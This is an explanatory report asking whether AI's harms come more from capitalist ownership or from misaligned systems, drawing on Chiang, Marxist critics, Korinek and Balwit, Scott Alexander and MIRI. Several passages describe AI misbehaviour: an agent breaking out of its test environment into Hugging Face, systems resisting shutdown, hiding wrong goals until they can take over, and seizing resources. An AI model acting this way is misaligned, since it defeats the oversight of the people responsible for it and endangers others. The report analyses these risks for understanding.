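# Are AI's harms better addressed as a problem of capitalist ownership or of misaligned systems?

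## What the two sides mean by ownership and by misalignment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now screen job applicants, choose what people see on social networks, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. There are two well-known accounts of why some of what they do is harmful. One is that private firms build and run them for profit, often at other people's expense, so the remedy is to change who owns them. The other is that nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intended, a technical problem that a government or a cooperative would face just as a company does.

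The best-known version of the ownership case is the writer Ted Chiang's claim that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest version of the technical case, arguing that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The two sides often talk past each other, partly because "ownership" and "misalignment" can each mean several things.

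### Ownership, profit and competition

Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners hold most productive assets, most people work for wages, and firms produce for profit. Scholars argue over the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) points out that each of the usual features existed long before anyone spoke of capitalism. Anything distinctive about capitalism must therefore lie in the combination.

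Critics of AI companies tend to treat private ownership, production for profit, and market competition as a single feature of capitalism, but each can exist without the others. Ownership is the legal right to decide how an asset is used and to keep what it earns, and someone can have one of these rights without the other. A person with a pension fund receives a small share of the earnings of hundreds of companies but has no say in how they are run. The trustees of a charity decide how to use its buildings but may not keep the surplus, so a non-profit can own a great deal without making anyone rich. The profit motive is the pressure on a firm to choose whatever raises its returns, and it can come from investors or competitors. Competition doesn't require private owners. A state airline competes with private ones for passengers, and its ministry may well tell it to make money. A private monopoly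 has an owner and a profit motive but hardly any competition.

Philosophers who write about socialism routinely distinguish private ownership, markets and production for profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* treats private ownership and markets as defining features of capitalism, and production for profit as a further feature that typically accompanies them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists profit separately. Market socialists want to keep extensive markets and end private ownership of most productive assets, and some of them see nothing inherently suspect in firms seeking profits on those terms. A state can also take over the economy without answering to the people who work in it, and many socialists would refuse to call the result socialism. This section therefore distinguishes public ownership from social ownership. Public ownership is ownership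 by a state or public body, anything from a minority shareholding to full nationalisation. Social ownership is the wider class, which also includes ownership by workers, cooperatives or trusts.

The distinction between private ownership and competition matters in practice for AI. A government could buy one of the leading AI companies and leave it to race the others, which would change the owner without reducing the rivalry. If all the companies merged into one private firm instead, the rivalry would end, but private ownership and the search for profit would continue. So a critic who shows that companies release AI products too early because their rivals are close behind has made a case against competition, but needs a further argument to make one against private ownership.

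Critics also disagree about what is wrong with capitalism in general. The political theorist Chiara Cordelli (2025), in *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, sorts them by their complaint. Liberal egalitarians such as John Rawls object to the distribution of wealth, because large inequalities undermine equal opportunity and equal political influence. Critics closer to Marx object to exploitation, in which owners keep part of the value that workers produce. A more recent group objects to domination, the power that owners hold over people who must work for them to live, and considers it wrong even when the employer is kind. Cordelli finds all three objections inadequate. She objects that capitalism leaves investment, and therefore the shape of the future, to private markets that are not under collective control.

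Critics of AI companies are usually also concerned about products that harm their users or third parties, though none of the complaints above is mainly about that. These harms are where the critics' subject overlaps with that of alignment researchers.

### What alignment is

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. It is hard because engineers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They choose a measure of success, run the system on a huge number of examples, and gradually adjust its internal numbers to raise that measure. The resulting system scores well but may not pursue what they had in mind, because the measure is nearly always a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they really want, such as a test score or time spent in an app. The computer scientist Gerrit Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable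 nor Sufficient*, traces the worry back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a machine a purpose had better be certain it is the purpose they want.

Economists have long studied a similar problem in employment. A hired worker arrives with her own goals, and her employer has to work around them with pay, bonuses and supervision. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, observe that the builder of an AI system has a more basic job, which is to supply the goals in the first place. They break this job into three steps. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets the system's task and runs it, has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions. Any of these steps can go wrong. In one of their examples, a man on his way to a party tells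 his phone to call Jon, meaning his brother, and the phone calls his boss at eleven at night.

That still leaves open whose goals should count, so Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment that writers on the subject had often blurred. Direct alignment means that an AI system pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The difference between them is externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who had no part in the decision.

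Two invented cases show the difference. Ted writes a program to sort job applicants' résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. But the data are already biased, and the program soon learns to make biased choices based on things that correlate with race, such as names, addresses and universities. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of direct alignment, because the program did not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommender for a social network and gives it the goal of keeping users as engaged as possible. It succeeds, but Mark then finds out that it is also sharply increasing political polarisation, and he leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal Mark gave it but harmed other people.

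The categories overlap more than you would expect from their definitions. Ted's rejected applicants had no say in his program either, so it fails them as well as him. Mark's case differs because nothing in his system is broken.

Korinek and Balwit also tell Mark's story with a different ending, in which the polarisation dismays him. They count that version as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and the damage are the same in both versions, and only Mark's attitude differs. So nobody can tell which sort of failure has occurred by inspecting the system alone. One has to know what the operator wanted, and operators have reasons not to be frank about that. Großmann warns that unless someone specifies the intention before the outcome is known, almost any harm can later pass for unintended. This would be convenient for a company in Mark's position,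 since a technical fault is easier to apologise for than a business decision.

Social alignment has an added difficulty because people in a society seldom all want the same thing. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule except dictatorship can meet a few mild conditions and always combine individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. Korinek and Balwit use a less demanding standard, calling a system socially aligned if it respects the choices on which people broadly agree, for example that saving lives is good and that discrimination against minorities is not.

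Korinek and Balwit measure social alignment against current norms, and a critic of capitalism may object to that. A company's AI system can cause a rival large losses by taking its customers and still be socially aligned by their definition, because present norms allow firms to compete. They do, however, count falling wages as an externality, and they want new norms on when AI developers should compensate people whose jobs are at risk. But someone who thinks the permission to compete for profit is itself the problem wants more than social alignment, as they define it, could deliver.

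### Which failure each side has in mind

The ownership critic is mostly thinking of Mark, and the alignment researcher mostly of Ted. In this report, "misalignment" without a qualifier means Ted's kind of failure, in which the system pursues something its operator did not intend.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) found several meanings of "alignment" in the research literature. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the task it is given. Others use the word for systems that do not create or worsen bad trends in society, so by their definition a recommender can be misaligned even when it maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished. The people who brought the phrase "AI alignment" into use around 2016 were worried about very capable future systems that work towards ends people would reject, and hide this until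 nobody can interfere. The result is usually called loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

Loss of control is Ted's problem on a much larger scale, and smaller instances have already happened. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models pursued a cybersecurity test so hard that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

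Fixing one kind of failure does not necessarily help with the other. If researchers solved direct alignment, Ted would get his fair program, but Mark would get a system even better at increasing engagement. An ownership critic may fairly ask who gains from a perfectly obedient machine. Conversely, a well-intentioned city council could commission a résumé screener and get one as unfair as Ted's. Jha and colleagues argue that work on one ideal of alignment can even set back another. For example, people who worry about misinformation welcome training a chatbot to make fewer false statements, but people who worry about loss of control may object unless the training comes with specific safeguards, because it makes the system more capable.

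### Cause, blame and remedy

Asking whether AI's harms are "better addressed as" one problem or the other raises three questions: what causes the harm, who is to blame for it, and which change would reduce it most. People who agree on one of these can disagree on the rest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on capitalism, some philosophers attribute a problem to capitalism only if the problem is distinctive to capitalism, capitalism is its primary cause, and the two occur together systematically. Several famous critiques fail these strict conditions. A biased screener in a state-run job centre would count against the claim that biased screening is distinctive to capitalism, but the profit motive might still make such bias more common.

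Großmann's model for blame, however, is the law of negligence, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted. Whether Ted was careless or merely unlucky depends on whether a competent programmer would have seen that addresses can stand in for race. In the version where Mark carries on, he does so knowingly.

The answers differ on the factory closures in the American "rust belt" in the early 1980s. Cordelli recounts how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates to fight inflation. Investors who might have put money into manufacturing held on to it, factories shut, and two million jobs disappeared. The factories were as productive as before, and people were willing to work in them. Private owners held the factories throughout, so private ownership alone cannot explain the timing of the closures, which Cordelli attributes to the rise in interest rates.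 It is hard to blame anyone, because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and the investors who held back were doing what most others in their place would have done.

Cordelli would put investment under democratic planning, a large change to an economic system that had stayed the same during the years of the closures. A more cautious reader might prefer a gentler rise in interest rates, or better support for the people who lost their jobs. Handing the factories to their workers, which many critics of private ownership would think of first, might have achieved rather little, because the plants would still have needed the same expensive credit.

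Cause, blame and remedy are also separate questions for Mark's recommender. Even if the pursuit of advertising revenue explains why he left it running, and he deserves the blame, it doesn't follow that a new owner is the best remedy. Korinek and Balwit suggest compulsory impact assessments, bans on the worst uses, and taxes on activities that harm outsiders, none of which would change who owns the network. Ted's failure is technical, but if a rule had required him to test the program for bias before using it, he might have caught the problem without any advance in alignment research.

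## The case that ownership is the problem

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang said in a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about AI, and most fears about technology, are really fears about capitalism. *Ted Chiang*, a post on the Kottke blog, reproduces the passage.

Chiang backed this up with a thought experiment in which every country worked like Denmark, with health care and child care for everyone, free college and perhaps a basic income. He expected that people would then worry much less about new technology. He argued that they mostly dread companies using a machine to lay them off or make their lives harder, and that companies do this to cut costs and raise profits, not because the machine requires it. He thought some technologies could still be harmful in such a world, but people could weigh the merits of each without also worrying about how corporations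 would use it against them.

Denmark, however, is a capitalist country. It stands out for how well people live after losing a job. Taken literally, the thought experiment supports a generous welfare state, not a change in ownership. Anyone who wants to change ownership has to explain why a safety net would not be enough. Socialists usually answer that a safety net lasts only as long as the wealthy lack the political power to cut it, and that AI will give its owners more of that power.

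### Which AI a company would buy

Chiang made a more careful argument in a 2023 essay for the New Yorker, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" McKinsey is a management consultancy that companies pay for advice on making more money. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) reprinted the essay's central passage in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*.

Chiang imagines that alignment researchers have succeeded in building an AI that obeys people completely and keeps checking that it hasn't misunderstood its instructions. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this AI is directly aligned. It could still do as much harm as McKinsey, because a company could ask it for the same things it asks of McKinsey.

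Chiang argues that building an AI that offers only solutions that are good for society would not solve the problem, because another developer can always build one that puts shareholder value above everything else. Companies that want advice will compare what the two would do for their shareholders, and most will buy the second. It can propose anything the principled AI can, as well as plans the principled AI would refuse to consider, so its best plan is at least as profitable and sometimes more so. Chiang points out that opening a high-minded consultancy would not remove the threat of McKinsey either, since the biggest companies would still hire whichever firm did more for their shareholders.

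Suppose a supermarket chain asks both systems how to reduce its wage bill. The principled one suggests better shift planning, which would save £2 million a year. The other suggests combining that with replacing full-time staff with part-timers who don't qualify for sick pay, which would save £5 million a year in total. If the chain chooses the principled system, it gives up £3 million a year and will have to justify that to its shareholders.

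The two systems give different advice only where the most profitable plan is harmful, and a law can change which plan is most profitable. If dodging sick pay carried a fine of £4 million a year, even an AI built purely to serve shareholders would advise against it. So regulation could prevent the harm without changing ownership, if regulators can see what companies are doing and are strong enough to punish it. Chiang's argument is much stronger against the hope that developers can solve the problem by themselves, because better engineering gives companies more kinds of AI to choose from without changing their incentive to choose the most profitable one.

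According to TIME, Chiang concluded that without structural economic changes, AI threatens to worsen inequality, weaken workers and strengthen a tech oligarchy. He asked what the point of efficiency is "if the money being saved isn't going anywhere except into shareholders' bank accounts". His complaint is about who gets the money, which higher taxes or stronger unions could address as well as a change of ownership could.

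### Machines, workers and owners

Marxists reach a similar conclusion by looking at how companies produce things rather than at what advice they buy. They start from competition, which the socialist publication Reform and Revolution (2026) explains by comparing a man who makes a ladder in his backyard with a company that makes a thousand an hour.

An example with invented prices shows how competition pushes firms to replace workers. Ladders sell for £100 and cost £90 to make, so every firm earns £10 on each. One firm then buys a machine that replaces some of its workers and cuts the cost to £75. It lowers its price to £95, earns £20 a ladder and takes customers from its rivals, who earn only £5 if they match the price. The rivals buy the machine too, and competition pushes the price down to £85. At that price, firms with the machine earn £10 a ladder and any firm without it loses £5. The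 firms end up with fewer workers and the same profit per ladder as before, but none could safely have refused the machine.

Marx stated this in terms of his labour theory of value, which holds that a product's value depends on the working time typically needed to make it. Most economists today reject that theory, but ordinary prices are enough to put ladder firms under this pressure. People who aren't socialists can accept this too. According to Liu's *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, David Ricardo, a classical economist who did not oppose private property, also thought that the displacement of workers by technology is built into the way the economy works.

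Investors also press companies to grow. According to Salon (2026), a share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so when a company stops growing, investors mark its shares down to a small fraction of their former price. In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) conclude that chief executives have much less freedom than they appear to, because one whose company earns less than investors expect soon loses the job to someone who will earn more. This explains the familiar excuse that if we don't do it, someone else will. They think any chief executive, however decent, faces the same pressure, so they blame the system and spend little time on the character of particular billionaires.

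The next part of the Marxist argument concerns knowledge and control rather than costs. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) traces it to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines. Babbage observed that a craftsman who does a whole job needs enough skill for its hardest part and enough strength for its heaviest, and his employer has to pay for both all day. An employer who splits the job up can buy exactly as much skill as each part needs. Splitting it up also makes each part simple enough for a tool to do. Marx described the same sequence, in which workers' movements become increasingly mechanical until a mechanism can take their place.

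In the 1970s the American writer Harry Braverman applied this to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, in which managers collected what workers knew, reduced it to rules and handed it back as written instructions. A machinist who alone knows how to make a part can bargain over his pay. Once the method is in the manager's files, the company can replace him with anyone who can follow the instructions. Employers have sometimes wanted machines mainly for this reason. Pasquinelli quotes Marx's remark that machinery was "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes", and adds that automation tends to arrive where labour is expensive and workers resist most.

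Mental work has gone the same way before. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided the labour of calculating logarithmic tables, and Babbage then tried to build that method into a machine, the Difference Engine. Pasquinelli sees today's AI as the latest stage. A company trains a model on a huge record of what people have written and made, then sells the ability to do similar work. He notes that some workers already have to buy tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text, and so pay to automate part of their own jobs. In a passage quoted on A Working Library, a website about books, Blix and Glimmer say that behind the talk of productivity, companies want to automate supervision and to lower wages by increasing the number of people who could do a given task.

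Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) take this line of thought furthest in *Inhuman Power*. The title comes from a sentence Marx wrote in 1844, "finally an inhuman power rules over everything", about workers who had lost control over what they made and how they made it. Dyer-Witheford and his co-writers argue that AI is the culmination of this process, the point at which the market system begins to run on its own, and they call it "the power of autonomous capital".

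They do not expect everyone to lose their jobs at once. In an interview with Brian Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford predicted that work would slowly become less secure and less skilled, and that workers would matter less and less to production. He called the result "a labor force without force". Early capitalism drove people off the land and into the factories, and he thinks AI could reverse this over centuries by pushing people out of production altogether. Because a few giant companies build their commercial priorities into the design of AI, he thinks most hopes of using it for liberation are futile unless people are willing to dismantle and expropriate the industry. For now, he advises refusal, such as strikes by gig workers and protests against surveillance. Other Marxists, known as left accelerationists, instead want to speed AI up because it could free people from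 wage labour and help a socialist economy to plan.

The theory also contains a puzzle, which Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out. For Marx the rate of profit is s/(c + v), where c is spending on machinery and materials, v is spending on wages, and s is the surplus value that workers produce beyond their wages. If a firm spends 50 on machinery and materials and 50 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 50, the rate of profit is 50/100, or 50 per cent. If it automates until it spends 95 on machinery and materials and 5 on wages, and exploits its remaining workers at the same rate, the surplus is 5 and the rate of profit is 5 per cent. With no workers, the rate is zero and nobody would invest.

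So on Marx's theory, capital that no longer needs workers cannot make a profit, which is a problem for anyone who expects it to rule over everything. Pasquinelli's answer is that displaced workers find new jobs and surplus rises again, so the result looks more like a cycle than a collapse. The problem doesn't arise for readers who reject the labour theory of value, because an automated ladder factory makes money as long as its ladders sell for more than they cost.

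### The argument in numbered steps

Chiang and the Marxists rely on different mechanisms, but one can combine them into a single argument. No one writer makes it in quite this form.

1. Private firms own and direct most of the leading AI systems. (Empirical.)
2. Investors and competitors push those firms, and the firms that buy AI from them, towards whatever raises returns. (Empirical.)
3. AI often raises returns in ways that harm people, above all by making workers cheaper and easier to control. (Empirical.)
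4. Developers will always be able to offer AI that puts returns first, and most firms will prefer it. (Empirical, a prediction that leans on step 2.)
5. So AI that does exactly what its operators want will not prevent these harms. (Follows from steps 3 and 4.)
6. Under social ownership, the pressure to raise returns at other people's expense would be much weaker. (Empirical.)
7. The harms of misalignment are smaller than these, or come from the same pressure. (Empirical.)
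8. So changing who owns AI is the better way to address its harms. (Follows from steps 5 to 7, if the change is feasible and doesn't cost more than it gains.)

The easiest of these claims to support is that the leading systems are privately owned. The journal article *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* cites figures from Stanford University that put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion by 2025, out of $344.7 billion worldwide. The US figure is about 83 per cent of the total and more than 23 times China's. The comparison with China needs care because the figures exclude government spending.

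The claim that AI harms workers is harder to judge, and Marxists disagree about it. Pasquinelli describes some who blame weak employment on falling profits and investment and think automation has little to do with it. Ly (2026), in *From Machinery to Social Reproduction*, argues that AI rearranges human labour and hides it from view more than it replaces it. Others expect AI to make people work harder. International Socialist Organisation's *Artificial Intelligence as Class Struggle* cites a study in the Harvard Business Review that followed a technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. With AI tools, staff worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. The article treats this as bosses driving workers harder, but the study found that people often did the extra work without being asked. The study also covered only one company, which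 is too little evidence to settle whether AI generally makes people work harder.

A commenter on Schneier's post raised a different objection, that Chiang writes as though nobody could be both a worker and a shareholder. Many people are both, but someone who loses her job is still much worse off even if her pension fund rises by a few pounds as a result, so this objection doesn't weaken Chiang's argument much.

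The argument depends most on the claim that social ownership would weaken the pressure, but most of its defenders spend little time on that claim. *The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026), a Marxist essay published by Triple Ampersand, addresses it directly and holds that no AI can be fair or aligned until society changes who owns production. The essay proposes testing any ethical question about technology by asking whether it would disappear if production were in common ownership. It applies this test to software that screens job applicants, arguing that researchers worry about whether the software is fair when the real injustice is that people have to compete for wages at all.

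The test gives an odd result for Ted's résumé screener, because a public hospital would still have more applicants than posts and could end up with the same bias. The essay is more persuasive about alignment. An employer and an employee negotiating over pay want different things, and no system can give both all they want, yet people who want to align AI with "human values" often write as if everyone had the same interests. Korinek and Balwit's standard of broad agreement avoids this difficulty, but it leaves out many of the conflicts that socialists care about most.

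Even if its other steps are sound, the argument still has to show that misalignment is a smaller problem or has the same cause. Selling people products that harm them and losing control of a machine are different kinds of failure, and we can't infer how likely the second is from how common the first is. In 2017, Chiang offered a reason to set aside the risk of losing control when he compared runaway AI to the companies that were warning about it.

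### Whether companies resemble runaway AI

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries. As the AI redesigns itself to work better, it concludes that it would get the most strawberries by destroying civilisation and covering the Earth with strawberry fields.

Chiang thought the strawberry-picking AI sounded like a technology company. A start-up, he argued, wants to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly, and it pays little attention to the damage. He gave the example of Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars and so persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings. Both the AI and the technology company also lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition. The AI never considers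 whether covering the planet in strawberries is a good idea. The people who run a company could consider such questions, but under capitalism they get no reward for it and learn to let the market decide what is good. Chiang found it ironic that technologists wanted to give AI goals that matched humanity's when nobody had managed to do so for Facebook or Amazon.

He thought the people who warned about AI were probably sincere, and he rejected the idea that their warnings were a ploy to distract the public from what the companies were doing. But he did not think the danger was real. He suggested that Musk and Bill Gates expected a superintelligent machine to stop at nothing because they had behaved that way themselves.

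Another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, drew the same comparison that December in a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. Boing Boing (2017) recommended the talk and reported that he too thought technology billionaires were projecting fears of their own businesses onto computers. In *Dude you broke the Future*, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He said they were invented sometime between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. A corporation has goals, can outlive everyone who works for it, and replaces its staff much as a body replaces its cells.

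Stross's most useful distinction is between a company's stated goal, which is to make cars, beer or insurance policies, and its unstated goal, which is to bring in revenue. Without revenue, it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. A company usually earns revenue by making its product, but sometimes it tries to rearrange the world so that the money comes in regardless. Revenue then works much like a proxy objective in an AI system. Stross dismissed superhuman AI as a religious idea in modern form, and he thought the history of companies was a better guide to how clever software would behave.

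The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted that companies and superintelligent machines would both be what he calls optimisers, which push relentlessly towards some goal and ignore whatever else people value. He added that evolution does the same for reproduction, and politics for winning elections. But he rejected the conclusion that fears about AI were absurd. He pointed out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star in important ways, and nobody thinks this proves that fusion power is impossible. If companies are dangerous because they optimise too hard for one thing, a machine that does the same would presumably be dangerous as well.

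Alexander was equally unimpressed by the argument about projection. In his experience, amateur psychologists who use the idea often end up dismissing real problems. When a woman says that her husband hates their children, they tell her that she must secretly hate them herself, and then it turns out that the husband was abusing them. Alexander also thought Chiang had criticized the wrong people, because the modern worry about AI came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley took it up only later. He compared Chiang's argument to claiming that global warming must be a projection of Hollywood's guilt, because Hollywood stars campaign against it and Hollywood has a problem with sexual harassment.

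Explaining why someone believes a claim does not show that the claim is false, though the explanation can matter when that person's word is the only evidence. If Musk's alarm had been the only reason to worry about AI, it would have been fair to ask whether he was really describing himself. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky had published arguments that readers can check without knowing anything about either man. Alexander did not set out those arguments in his post. When a reader complained, he answered that he would reply to an argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one. His post therefore shows that Chiang's reasons for dismissing the danger are bad, but it does little to show that the danger is real.

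In his argument about AI itself, Chiang found it strange that a machine could be clever enough to solve problems no human could, yet never ask whether its plan was a good idea. But companies are full of people who can ask that question, and by his own account this makes almost no difference to what the companies do. Alexander says the same of Facebook, whose staff all know that people value time with their friends away from a screen, though the company has no incentive to act on it. If understanding what people value doesn't make a company respect it, there is no obvious reason why it should make a machine do so. The comparison with companies therefore counts against Chiang's dismissal of the danger.

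Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One commenter argued that Chiang was writing about capitalism, and was saying only that it is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is. Another suggested worrying about both. The first comment is a fair description of most of the essay. Its warning about companies does not depend on any forecast about machines, and Alexander's reply gives no reason to think better of Uber's car loans. But Chiang also wrote that sincere fears of superintelligence need not "reflect a real threat", and that nobody needs to worry about Google's DeepMind research division. Those are claims about AI, and he supported them mainly by pointing out that a Go-playing program was no use for physical tasks and that robots were a long way from cooking scrambled eggs.

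Blix and Glimmer have since put forward a more guarded version. They suspect that people who imagine a superintelligence with a will of its own are often describing AI as capital, because so far people have seen technology act autonomously only in the form of capital. That view became harder to defend after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. Commercial pressure may have contributed to the break-in, but that is a separate claim about what caused the failure and would need its own evidence.

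Not everyone on the ownership side shares Chiang's confidence that runaway AI is a fantasy. Dyer-Witheford, in his interview with Justie, mentioned the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warnings about existential threats from AI as one of several developments that confirmed his book's perspective. A critic of capitalism can take such warnings seriously and still hold the selection argument and the Marxist account of machinery, since neither depends on AI staying weak or obedient. But the critic can then no longer use the resemblance between companies and machines to show that misalignment is the smaller problem.

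The resemblance also raises doubts about whether new owners would be better. If politics is an optimiser too, as Alexander says, a state-owned AI laboratory would answer to people who want to win elections. That might well be better than answering to people who want to raise a share price, but supporters of state ownership have to argue why.

Chiang ended his 2017 essay by asking companies to recognise the consequences of their behaviour and do better, "not to abandon capitalism completely". His later argument about McKinsey shows why that appeal was unlikely to work. A company that changes its behaviour still has to compete with companies that haven't, and its shareholders can sell their shares.

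## The case that misaligned systems are the problem

In his reply to Chiang, Scott Alexander traced the modern worry about AI to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky but did not explain their reasons. Yudkowsky has since explained his at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes much the same case in the essay *The Problem*.

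Both are about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every kind of mental work. MIRI's research leaders think that unless governments intervene soon, the chance that it will cause human extinction is more than 90 per cent. Owners are relevant to only a few parts of the argument.

### From training to loss of control

The argument starts from the fact that engineers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that a model's billions of internal numbers, known as weights, are random at first. Training adjusts them until the model gives intelligent answers, but no engineer decides what any particular weight is for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant, which a gardener can do with water and sunlight, without knowing about DNA. Ownership makes no difference at this step, since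 a university that trained a model this way would have just as much trouble reading the weights as a company would.

Training of this kind rewards behaviour without directly setting the system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to show how the resulting goals can differ from what was rewarded. Our ancestors were more likely to survive if they found energy-rich food, so natural selection gave us a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories as such. The difference hardly mattered for most of history, but then people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. Similarly, a model trained to win human approval might acquire an internal goal that leads to helpful behaviour during training but very different behaviour once the model has more power. For example, it might drug people because that is the surest way to make them express happiness.

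Researchers divide this difficulty into outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal for a system, and inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into it. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because the choice of goal doesn't matter until developers can install one.

The comparison with evolution shows that a mismatch can happen, but it is weaker evidence that one nearly always will. Nobody checked evolution's results, whereas engineers can test a model and retrain it. MIRI accepts that training is much less haphazard than natural selection, but still expects a mismatch because both processes find simple solutions first and then build on them.

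MIRI gives two reasons why a superintelligence would pursue goals. The first is that the companies that own AI systems are trying to make them do so, because customers will pay for software that can finish a long job. The second, more general reason is that nobody can complete a long task in an unpredictable world without repeatedly finding new ways around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale. It keeps trying to win, and switches plans when its opponent blocks one. A health ministry that wanted an AI to run a vaccination campaign would need it to be just as persistent.

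An AI system can achieve nearly any goal more easily if it has more money, computing power and influence, and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal. A capable system could therefore resist shutdown because it can't finish its task while it is off, even if it has no instinct for survival. It could also harm people without disliking them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most people wish orangutans well, yet we destroy their forests because we want the land.

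MIRI argues that David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage fails when the stronger party would gain more by taking what the weaker one has than by trading with it. Under that law, even a party that is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one. But suppose a researcher does eight hours of research a day, and the land and energy that keep the researcher alive could instead run computers that do a hundred. A system whose only goal was research would get more done by taking the land.

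Engineers usually improve software by releasing it, finding the faults and fixing them. The last step in the argument is MIRI's claim that this would fail with a superintelligence, because a system with the wrong goal would have reason to stop anyone from changing it. Testing it before release might not help, since a clever enough system could behave well until it had a real chance to take over. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse power by how they play a board game when they know you are watching.

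MIRI does blame the companies for some of the danger, accusing them of carelessness about security and of using their alignment work as cover to ward off regulation. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, then disbanded it ten months later after a wave of resignations. The team's leader, Jan Leike, said that the company had starved it of resources. Critics of private ownership could cite the same events in support of their own argument.

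MIRI doubts that a generously funded crash programme would do any better, because very few people can tell a sound alignment proposal from a fatal one, and many others have reasons to oversell their favourite. It concludes that the outcome would be the same whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship built the system. A ministry or a workers' cooperative might be less tempted to hurry, but if it used the same methods it would be no better able to choose the system's goals. MIRI therefore wants an international halt to development rather than just better developers.

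### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of part of the argument. In its model, a robot changes the world on behalf of a person who cares about L features of it, but she can include only J of those features in the robot's objective, where J < L. She always prefers more of any feature, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another.

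Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every feature omitted from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective. It would therefore not yet have settled.

A simple example, not taken from the paper, shows the harm this can do. A website divides ten front-page slots between entertainment, x, and news, y, so x + y = 10. Its operator wants to maximise the benefit to readers, U = √x + √y. The square roots mean that each extra slot of either kind adds less than the one before. An even split gives √5 + √5, or about 4.47. But if the operator tells her program only to maximise x, it fills all ten slots with entertainment, and the benefit falls to √10, or about 3.16.

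The program may look useful to an operator who checks only the early results. If the page starts with two slots of entertainment and eight of news, the benefit is 4.24. It rises to 4.47 as the program moves towards an even split, then falls to 4 when entertainment fills nine slots.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender much like Mark's. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into its objective. The total benefit rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The same eventually happens with any other pair of features. A public broadcaster would probably choose a different pair from a company funded by advertising, and many people might prefer the broadcaster's choice. But the broadcaster would still have to leave something out, because some things people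 value are very hard to measure.

Reducing a feature to its minimum isn't always a mistake. If readers cared ten times as much about entertainment as about news, so that U = x + 0.1y, the page with ten slots of entertainment would score 10 and the even split only 5.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem about when the losses can grow without limit. Roughly, the world must become either impossible or undesirable when pushed too far in any direction, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall to a disastrous level. The front page cannot produce a disaster, because the amount of news cannot fall below zero.

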